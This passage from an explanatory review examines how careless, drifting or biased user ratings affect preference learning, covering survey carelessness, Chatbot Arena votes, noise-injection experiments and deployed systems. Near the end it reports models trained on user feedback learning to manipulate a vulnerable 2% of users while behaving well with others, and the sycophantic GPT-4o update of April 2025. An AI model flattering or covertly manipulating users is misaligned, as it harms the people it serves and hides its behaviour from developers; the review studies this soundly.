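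People are not fully consistent even when the task is plain classification. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person assigned topics to news texts twice and reached a self-agreement of about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4o reached 0.93 on the same task. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared annotations that one reader made of the same myths months apart. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The sequence of labels was also much the same, but each label started a step earlier or later. The study covers only one reader and does not concern preferences, but it shows that an attentive person's inconsistencies are not always random.

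Repeated ratings can reveal random clicking if the developer knows how consistent attentive users are. Suppose attentive users repeat their thumb 80% of the time. If a user tosses a coin for 30% of all ratings, both ratings of an item are attentive with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$, and otherwise they match half the time:

$$0.49 \times 0.8 + 0.51 \times 0.5 \approx 0.65$$

Enough repeats would reveal the drop from 80% to 65%. The same test can't detect one-sided clicking, because someone who always presses thumbs-down matches their earlier ratings every time and so appears perfectly reliable.

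### Careless answers in surveys

Psychologists have been trying to count inattentive people for longer, because they rely on questionnaires and some respondents tick boxes without reading. Meade and Craig (2012), in *Identifying Careless Responses in Survey Data*, estimated that about 10% to 12% of undergraduates who filled in a long survey for course credit answered carelessly. Other estimates run from a few percent to nearly half of respondents.

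Much of this range comes from how studies define carelessness. Suppose every respondent has a 2% chance of a lapse on each of 100 questions. Then 2% of the answers are careless and nobody is careless throughout, but 87% of respondents have at least one lapse ($1 - 0.98^{100}$). A researcher would report 0% if they counted only people who ignored the whole questionnaire, and 87% if they counted everyone who lapsed at least once. A single trap question would catch about 2% of these respondents.

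These percentages don't apply directly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Students who need course credit have to finish the questionnaire even when they are bored, whereas chatbot users can ignore the rating buttons, and most bored users probably do. Careless ratings should therefore be rarer than careless survey answers, unless the product interrupts people and requires a rating.

Surveys also measure the share of people who are careless, while a preference model learns from individual ratings. If 10% of users are careless but rate five times as often as the others, they supply $50/140$, or 36%, of the ratings. Survey researchers usually have dozens of answers from each person to compare, but many users of a product leave only one or two ratings.

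### How few answers get a rating

In 2022 Meta put a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, where users could give each message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Users who gave a thumbs-down were asked to pick a reason from a menu. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that users of the smaller version of the chatbot liked 3.4% of 15,088 messages and disliked 3.2%. Users of the larger version liked 4.0% of 9,197 messages and disliked 3.0%. About 93% of messages got no rating. The most common complaint about both versions was that the chatbot had gone off topic or ignored the user, closely followed by nonsensical or incorrect messages.

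The 2025 figure from Meta AI is far lower than BlenderBot 3's, with hearts on about 0.1% of messages. The two are hard to compare because a heart can only express approval and takes a long press, while visitors to the BlenderBot 3 demonstration knew they were trying out a research project. But even at the higher rate, a developer learns very little about most answers.

Among the rated messages from the smaller BlenderBot 3, 52% were likes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) mentions the ratio of negative to positive feedback as one metric developers might use to judge this chatbot. Developers can learn little from this ratio about users as a whole, because the share of all messages that users approved of could be anywhere from 3.4%, if they were dissatisfied with every message they didn't rate, to about 97%, if they were satisfied with all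 of those messages.

The truth must lie somewhere between these extremes, but even a moderate difference in who responds can distort the approval rate. Suppose users rate carefully and honestly and are satisfied with 80% of answers, but they rate 4% of the answers they like and 12% of those they dislike. The log will then contain 3.2 thumbs-up and 2.4 thumbs-down per 100 answers, an approval rate of 57%.

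A small group can also supply a large share of the ratings. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that the most active 1% of Chatbot Arena voters cast 22% of the votes they analysed. A system that learns from such votes mostly learns about people who like to vote, and their habits, good or bad, influence it more than anyone else's.

A burst of ratings also has more influence when ratings are rare. At BlenderBot 3's rate of about 7% of messages, a user would normally take about 210 messages to leave the 15 ratings that the user at the station left in two minutes.

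### Ratings that fall because expectations rise

If a user's ratings of an unchanged assistant grow steadily more negative over a year, a developer might suspect that the user has stopped paying attention. Chatbot Arena is an unusually good place to test this, because many of its models were fixed versions, visitors learned the models' names only after voting, and they could vote that both answers were bad.

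Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and, for the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

If voters had become less attentive, they should also have become worse at picking the stronger model. They didn't, at least in 2024, when 92% of these votes were cast. When voters picked one of the two answers, they picked the stronger model's 66.5% of the time, with no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In Cai and Li's equation, the margin over a coin toss is proportional to attentiveness, and here it is 16.5 points. The 95% interval allows this margin to have shrunk by at most 1.9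 points over the seven months. If nothing else changed, attentiveness can therefore have fallen by about 12% at most, far too little to explain the rise. (The evidence for 2023 is weaker. The stronger model's share did fall in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of models.)

The change also appears within individual voters. Among voters who returned over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. For the same voter on the same pair of models, it rose by 2.30 points a month, although this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers on their first vote for each month later that they arrived. Chen and colleagues conclude that people had become used to better AI, on the site or elsewhere, and judged the old models by a higher standard.

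The rise doesn't seem to come from people asking harder questions. The log doesn't contain the questions, but it has labels for their language, subject and difficulty. Adjusting for these barely changes the result (1.63 points a month), and on easy English questions the rise is still 1.30 points. Changes to the website don't explain it either, since the rise also appears in the periods between them. However, the voter identifiers are based on network addresses, so one identifier can cover several people. It is also unclear from the votes whether voters raised their standards or became less careless, reading more closely and noticing more of the flaws.

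A thumbs-down is an absolute judgment like "both are bad", so the same drift could affect it. A user who approved 70% of short answers last year and approves 55% now may still prefer short answers but expect more from them. An assistant that compares this year's short answers with last year's long ones would get the preference wrong. Similarly, a filter that discounts users whose ratings suddenly turn negative would also discount people who had only raised their standards, although a burst of negative ratings takes minutes and this drift took months.

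Chen and colleagues found that fixed models can serve as a reference. For 18 models with enough votes, they used other models' pairs to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracted it, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could do something similar with thumbs ratings by continuing to show some answers from an unchanged model, though some users would then get outdated answers.

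### The dispute over feedback in conversation

Users who never use the rating buttons often react in words, by correcting the assistant or repeating a request more precisely. This takes more effort than a tap, so people presumably do it more carefully. Researchers disagree about whether models can learn much from these reactions.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chats, LMSYS from Chatbot Arena and WildChat from a free chatbot service. They read 34 WildChat conversations in full and found some form of feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They defined feedback broadly and counted requests like "Could you label y-axis in this plot?". Praise was rare, and some of it was a poor training signal because users tended to praise the model when it complied with requests it should have refused.

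For the training experiments, Liu and colleagues needed far more feedback than they could label by hand, so they had GPT-4o-mini find it. On the conversations they had labelled completely, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback really were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback there was. They then took requests where the user had seemed unhappy with the answer and had GPT-4o-mini write a new one, either from the request alone or with the user's complaint in view. Two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, learned from 20,000 conversations in each condition. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. For WildChat, the scores were:

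| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, marked as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
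| New answers to criticised requests, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions, but on the harder ones it gave clearly worse scores than ignoring the complaint. The LMSYS data show the same pattern on WildBench. The method in the second row is the closest to learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the model learns only that a user was pleased or displeased. This method helped Mistral, but it barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. Most of the larger gains in the table probably come from copying a stronger model, since even training on new answers to random requests produces them.

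Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the new answers. On LMSYS, it rated the answer written with the complaint in view higher 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. This suggests a basic problem with such training, because the complaint often adds something the user hadn't said before, and the model is then trained to give the amended answer to the original request.

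Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that automatic judges miss the improvement. In their first experiment, they started with good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model plant an error in each, in four different ways, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. Two models then revised the 2,000 faulty answers, with or without simulated feedback about the error. In the second experiment, they used 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem:

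| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then picked out the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better overall. It should have chosen the fixed one every time. For planted errors, it chose the fixed one in 54.6% of cases when the larger model wrote the revisions and 80.9% when the smaller model did. For real conversations, those rates were 34% and 54%.

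The results on planted errors are more convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong, and human checkers largely agreed with the "fixed" verdicts (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). In the real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, so when the judge passes over a supposedly fixed answer there, the "fixed" verdict may be wrong rather than the judge's choice. The test also favours the revisions with feedback, because it checks whether a revision follows the user's comment, which only one of the two writers had seen.

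Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not train a model, so their experiments don't overturn Liu and colleagues' results. A comment can help fix the answer it refers to and still teach a model little about the next question, or teach it the wrong thing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that some feedback applies only to the user who gave it. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the comment shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. Their filter classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. Liu and colleagues did not filter their data this way, which may explain some of their disappointing scores. If so, about half of the feedback can mislead a shared model even though the people who gave it were paying attention.

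### The share of careless thumbs

None of these studies measures what share of thumbs in a deployed assistant is careless. The closest is BlenderBot 3, in which Shuster and colleagues had three paid crowdworkers judge messages that users had already rated. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Weighted by how common likes and dislikes were, the overall disagreement was about 26%. If the crowdworkers were always right and all the disagreement came from random clicking, about 51% of the ratings would have been random, because a random click is wrong half the time. If the disagreement came entirely from differences in taste, none would have been random.

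Even the 26% is hard to interpret, because Shuster and colleagues counted a message as disliked if any of the three crowdworkers disliked it. If the three judged independently, each needed to dislike only 11% of the messages that users had liked to produce the 30% disagreement. Similarly, each would have disliked only about 41% of the messages that users had disliked, although together they disliked 79%. Shuster and colleagues planned to investigate whether adversarial users caused the disagreements, but bored users could have caused them too.

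Zhao and colleagues said in 2024 that they had no way to estimate the share of careless votes on Chatbot Arena, and the much larger log that Chen and colleagues used isn't enough to estimate that share either. In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that picked one of the two answers. Because of the ambiguity that Cai and Li describe, that result is consistent with any attentiveness from 0.33 to 1. The log records when each vote arrived, but not the text of the answers or how long the voter spent reading them.

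## Experiments that add careless ratings to training data

Nobody knows what share of real ratings is careless, but in an experiment researchers can set the share themselves. They take ratings that they assume to be clean, corrupt a fraction of them, train one model on the original set and another on the corrupted set, and compare the two models. The sets differ only in the added errors, so any difference between the models beyond the usual variation between training runs must come from those errors. Repeating the comparison with larger fractions shows how fast the damage grows. These experiments can't show how often people rate carelessly in a real product, because the researchers picked the fractions.

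Results from different experiments need converting before they can be compared, because some researchers replace ratings with random ones, while others flip them to the opposite choice. Flipping 10% of the ratings adds as many errors as replacing 20% of them with random ones.

The starting data may also contain many errors. Many experiments use HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between chatbot answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of these choices are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, estimates 10% to 15%, based on Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreeing with each other about 63% of the time. That looks too low, since 63% agreement would mean an error rate of almost 25% if both groups erred independently and equally often. But 39% looks too high, at least if the errors are random. A model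 can't predict random errors, so it could match at most 61% of the choices in a test set with 39% random errors, yet a reward model that Wu trained on the original choices matched about 67%. Perhaps many of the choices counted as errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

### Random votes on Chatbot Arena

Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and treated the resulting ranking as the truth. They then gave 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes random labels and checked where three arbitrarily selected models ranked. For comparison, they repeated the test with adversarial votes that always favoured the selected model.

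| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random | 10% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 | 28 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved by five places, but in opposite directions. The movements also didn't grow steadily with the share of random votes. Llama-2-13b-chat was two places below its original rank at 5% and five places above it at 10%. Random votes don't favour any model, so most of the movement is probably luck.

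The three models together appear in fewer than 10% of the votes, or at most about 1,800 votes each on average. If we ignore ties, replacing a tenth of 1,800 votes with coin tosses typically moves a model's win rate by about half a percentage point through chance. That can be enough to move the model past several neighbours in a crowded part of the ranking. But a win rate measured on 1,800 votes is already uncertain by about 1.2 points, so a second sample of entirely careful votes could reshuffle these models just as much. The experiment therefore shows that mid-table ranks are fragile, and careless votes are only one thing that can change them. Zhao and colleagues tested only three models and reported a single rank for each noise level, with no margin of error.

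The adversarial votes moved all three models up, by 4, 7 and 11 places. Clicks that consistently favour one side do more than change the order of close competitors, which fits the theory of one-sided clicking.

### Careful annotators who disagree

If careful voters mostly agreed, a developer could find careless ones by looking for people who disagree with the rest. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the four computer science students mentioned earlier. The students judged how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3 answered open-ended research questions. They rated thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately, which should have been easier than giving one overall rating, and they could ask the researchers for clarification.

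Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.06 and ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across four pairs of models and five criteria. If every judgment were a choice between two equally popular options, a kappa of 0.06 would mean that two careful people agree 53% of the time, while someone tossing a coin agrees with either of them 50% of the time. To distinguish 53% from 50% with a margin of two standard errors, a developer would need about 1,200 comparisons from the voter in question, and few visitors vote that often.

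This is why careless votes are so hard to tell from arbitrary ones on open-ended questions. Four students are a small sample, though, and voters would presumably agree more on questions with a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing voters' overall rankings of the models instead, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which model is better. They also suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which might make bored visitors think or abstain.

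However, people can justify a choice without having considered it carefully. Wu asked 50 paid participants to choose between pairs of chatbot answers. In 200 trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants didn't point out the switch in 91% of these trials. In 21%, they praised something that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. The switch was harder to notice because the page didn't show the two answers side by side. Still, a developer who read these explanations would have taken them for signs of careful rating.

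### From corrupted choices to worse answers

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how errors in preference data affect a model trained on it. A T5 model with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies. To start with clean labels, the researchers used scores from a larger model, with 11 billion parameters, to define which of the two was better. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels and trained the small model on them with DPO. Finally, the larger model compared the trained model's answers with those from before training. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had not improved the answers.

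Up to an error rate of about 30%, each additional 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, which corresponds to 90% random clicks, training still did slightly more good than harm. At 50%, the win rate fell below one half. The warning in the paper's abstract that 10 points of noise can lower performance by 30 points applies only above 40% error, where at least four in five choices would have to be random clicks. The trained model is also tiny by present standards, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

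The same pattern of slow decline followed by a sharp drop appears in newer experiments. Wu flipped choices in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. DeBERTa's accuracy on 8,552 held-out pairs fell as follows:

| Choices flipped | Random clicks with the same effect | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points |
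| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points |

Flipping 10% of the training choices lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the model's preference changed on 11% of the test pairs. About 6% of all pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two models trained on clean data. Errors in the held-out choices also make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. If a quarter of those choices are wrong at random, the measured drop is half the real one.

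The score gap between the better and worse answers shrank much sooner than accuracy fell. Flipping 16% of the choices halved the gap in DeBERTa, and flipping 33% halved it in Gemma. Similarly, under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference for an 80% preference halves when 22% of the choices are flipped. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss this change, and the size of the gap matters whenever several scores are added together.

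Although the errors were random, they also made DeBERTa rely more on superficial features such as length. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 on the original data to 0.29 with 30% of the choices flipped. With 50% flipped, the choices contained no information about quality, yet the ranking of the answers still correlated with length (rank correlation 0.39).

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With 50% of the choices flipped, the selected answers were no better than random ones. The corrupted model's scores for its selections kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer looking at those scores would have seen steady progress. The judge was the model trained on the original choices, so the comparison favours that model.

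Both reward models are small. Wu notes that production models typically have 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or more. Gemma tolerated more errors than the smaller DeBERTa, so even larger reward models may be more robust, but two architectures are too few to establish this. Larger models might also learn subtler superficial patterns that hide the damage.

How much error a model tolerates also depends on the task. In some experiments on mathematics training, a program checks the model's answers, and researchers corrupt the reference answers or the program's verdicts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted rewards, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe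 level of error, with measurable losses at 20% to 30%. The papers disagree partly because the first counts a model as robust if its results stay close to those on clean data, while the second counts any measurable loss as harm. Neither paper studied user ratings, for which no program can establish the right answer.

### Why the kind of error matters

Two sets of choices with the same number of errors can teach a model different things. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) explains this with a short formula. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in quality between two answers and $q(|\Delta|)$ the probability that the rater gets the comparison wrong. If a correct choice counts as $+1$ or $-1$, depending on which answer is better, then the average choice is

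$$\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\,\bigl(1-2q(|\Delta|)\bigr)$$

If raters err 15% of the time on every pair, each comparison keeps 70% of its weight on average. If they instead err 40% of the time on close pairs and 2% of the time on clear ones, the close pairs keep only 20% of their weight but the clear ones keep 96%. A model can then still learn the large differences almost undisturbed. A rater who favours whichever answer comes first also adds a bias that depends only on the order of presentation.

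Gao and colleagues tested whether errors on close pairs therefore do less harm than errors spread over all pairs. They compared random flips with errors that become more likely the closer two answers are, and with errors from a judge whose scores contain random noise. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same harm, possibly because the higher rates required very unreliable raters, who often got even clear pairs wrong.

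The kinds of error did differ in how easily Gao and colleagues could repair the damage. They removed every pair for which the larger model's scores gave less than 80% certainty about which answer was better. This discarded more than half of the data but improved the results for errors on close pairs and for noisy scores. It didn't help with random flips, such as those from a bored user who rates at random, because these are just as common among clear pairs. The filter also relied on the larger model that defined which answers were truly better, and a developer doesn't have such a model.

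Wu found the opposite of what the theory suggests. He reversed either the 30% of choices with the clearest difference or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the close ones nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed 40% of DeBERTa's verdicts, almost as many as pure noise did. Reversing the clear ones changed only 23%, about the same as reversing a random 30%. The formula doesn't settle this case, because its reassuring conclusion about close pairs assumes that raters are right more often than wrong, and Wu made every choice in the selected group wrong. He argues that close pairs contribute most to what the reward model learns. That explanation seems incomplete, since Bradley-Terry training reacts more strongly to a reversed clear pair than to a reversed close one. Still, the result shows that the error rate alone does not predict the damage.

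### A small model that learns every night

In all of these experiments, training happens once. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a system that keeps learning from its own work, so an early mistake affects the data it collects later. A small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 shopping requests a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt in words. Every night, the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on a fixed set of 50 other requests, scored from 0 to 100. Kongsilp ran 127 such simulations across WebShop and a customer-service benchmark, each lasting between two weeks and a year.

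Noise in this study means a failed attempt that the judge accepts as a lesson. The users aren't careless, but they are often polite, and the judge may mistake "thank you so much for trying" for approval.

When the judge had access to the true outcome, the exam score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score rose to 55 in the first week and fell to 27 by day 14. In the year-long runs, the model also used the user's words when judging itself, but its score peaked at about 52 and ended at 5.

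Kongsilp also built a separate small model to classify the user's reactions, and improved it twice. The second version often mistook polite thanks for a sign of success. In three of its five runs, the system learned from one to three failures misclassified this way on the first night, and its exam score dropped to between 0 and 3 by the next day and never recovered. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. This reduced the share of cases where the user gave up or politely complained that it misclassified as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. In four of its five runs, the system scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. In the fifth, the system collapsed after learning from a single case where the user politely gave up.

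The first night is the most useful part of the study for understanding short bursts of bad feedback, because all runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used one of the three readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Of the other thirteen, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. A system with a reader learned from at most six attempts on the first night, so one mistake could make up most of its training, just as a burst of bad feedback can make up most of a new user's profile.

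The runs that collapsed had trouble recovering for a reason like the one Denrell describes. The main skill the model learned in this shop was completing a purchase. After a collapse, it bought something in only 4% of exam tasks, compared with 19% before any training, so it had hardly any successes to relearn that skill from.

The study is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that adds errors on purpose, because the failures got in through the readers' own mistakes and five of the six collapses happened with the second version. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81), but Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed can only produce failures. The four surviving runs with the third reader also fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though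 at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, but it isn't clear whether this caused the decline.

Kongsilp's last experiment used a customer-service benchmark in which the simulated customer couldn't see whether the agent had changed a booking or an order. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for failures, and 80% of the attempts it learned from had failed. After this training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 4% of exam tasks, down from 23%. But a model that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%, and with three runs each, the difference between the two isn't statistically significant. Even attentive users can give wrong feedback when they lack the information to judge, as these customers did.

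### A method that ignores irrelevant replies

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports much more robust learning, but from the user's next message instead of a rating. The system computes how likely the model was to write each word of its answer, then recomputes these probabilities with the user's reply added to the prompt. It penalizes words that become less likely and rewards words that become more likely. For example, if a user replies "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone", the system penalizes the word "Hey" in the original email.

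Noise here means a reply unrelated to the answer. If the user follows the email with "What is 27*4?", the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from the reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed this with example exchanges but did not add a known share of irrelevant replies and measure the effect.

They did compare curated with uncurated conversations. The curated set comes from a filter that kept about 3% of the WildChat conversations, those with signs of feedback such as complaints or requests for changes. The other set is a random sample of WildChat. Both have about 14,000 conversations, and Qwen3-8B learned from each:

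| Benchmark | Before training | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The random conversations did no serious harm, which supports the claim of robustness, but they removed about half of the gains on the first two benchmarks and nearly all of them on the others. Nobody counted the irrelevant replies in either set, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss those replies caused.

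The method can exploit the fact that an irrelevant reply, such as the sum about 27 and 4, has no bearing on the email. A careless thumbs-down provides no such clue, because it always looks like a verdict on the answer and has no text that could reveal that the user wasn't paying attention. If a bored user typed "too long" after every answer, the method would presumably treat the complaint as a real judgment of the answer.

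The method would also act quickly. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B won more than 85% of comparisons with its original version after only 50 interactions. In another test, the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon changed its style to match. This is the right response to a real change of taste, but the experiment included no user whose taste only seemed to change, so it didn't test whether the method can tell the difference.

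### When 2% of users reward harmful behaviour

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. Some of these users were vulnerable to manipulation and rewarded harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

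These ratings are exploitable rather than careless. The vulnerable users consistently rewarded a particular kind of answer, so the model could get more approval by producing it. Users who rate at random or always press thumbs-up give every kind of answer the same average approval, so their ratings don't train the model to treat them differently. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 2% careless users would cause comparable harm.

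It does show that a large majority of other users offers little protection if the conversation reveals which group a user belongs to. The model can then learn a different behaviour for each group, so the ratings of the 98% never outweigh those of the 2%. Careless clicks could have a similar effect if they were one-sided and came from a recognisable situation, as with Meta's hearts at the end of conversations. A small group is also easy to miss in testing. A random check of 50 conversations would miss a group of 2% more than a third of the time ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$).

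### Errors that arrive in a burst

None of these experiments adds its errors in a burst. The usual procedure, as described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), is to swap the preferred and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs, drawn uniformly at random from the whole dataset. This spreads the errors evenly over users, subjects and time. Wu's targeted reversals concentrate the errors on close or clear pairs, but not on one user or one moment.

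The timing of careless ratings makes no difference to a preference model that counts all ratings equally, but it does affect the online assistant in the short-answers case. The assistant's estimate ended at 0.14 after the burst of 15 thumbs-down. If those ratings were scattered at random among the 20 careful ones, the estimate would end at about 0.41 on average. An experiment that spreads its errors evenly would therefore underestimate the immediate damage a burst does to an online system.

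A direct test would need ratings with user identifiers and times. Researchers could insert the same 15 wrong ratings into a user's history, either scattered or in a row, and could also vary whether the errors are random or one-sided. They could then measure how the system treats short answers and how many careful ratings it needs to recover. They would have to report results separately for the affected users and type of answer, since 15 errors would hardly change an average over the whole dataset.

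## What happened in deployed systems that learned from users' ratings

Companies that run AI products have the user identifiers and times that such a test would need. But in the updates their published reports describe, several things usually changed at once, and ratings were only one part of the training. The developers sometimes learned what had gone wrong only after release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

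On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described in detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory, fresher data and other changes. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified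 the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the total by 0.12 towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.18 with one change and by 0.06 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training starts to favour it.

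Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model and the company compared their behaviour with everyone else's. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, and the model had just been trained to get good ones, so the test could hardly show that the ratings were the wrong target. No test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

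OpenAI monitored the model for two days, including user feedback, and concluded that it was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

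Outside commentators gave simpler explanations than OpenAI did. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) attributed the problem to the thumbs buttons alone. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that training on thumbs or A/B tests will always push a model towards sycophancy. He may be right about the direction, but this doesn't explain why this update went so wrong, since OpenAI says it regularly uses thumbs ratings to shape its models. OpenAI called its own diagnosis an early assessment of several combined changes. It did not publish the weights or a comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal.

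Neither statement shows that the ratings were careless. Attentive users could have produced the same result, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated sycophantic answers higher after real conversations. Random clicks spread evenly over all answers would only have weakened the measured preference for flattery.

### Four faults in ratings of Meta's character chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives a more detailed account of what goes wrong with such signals. It describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, which Meta measured in week-long A/B tests as breadth (the average share of periods in which a user is active) and depth (the total activity of users who are active at all). Seven of the eight versions tested after the public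 launch improved on both.

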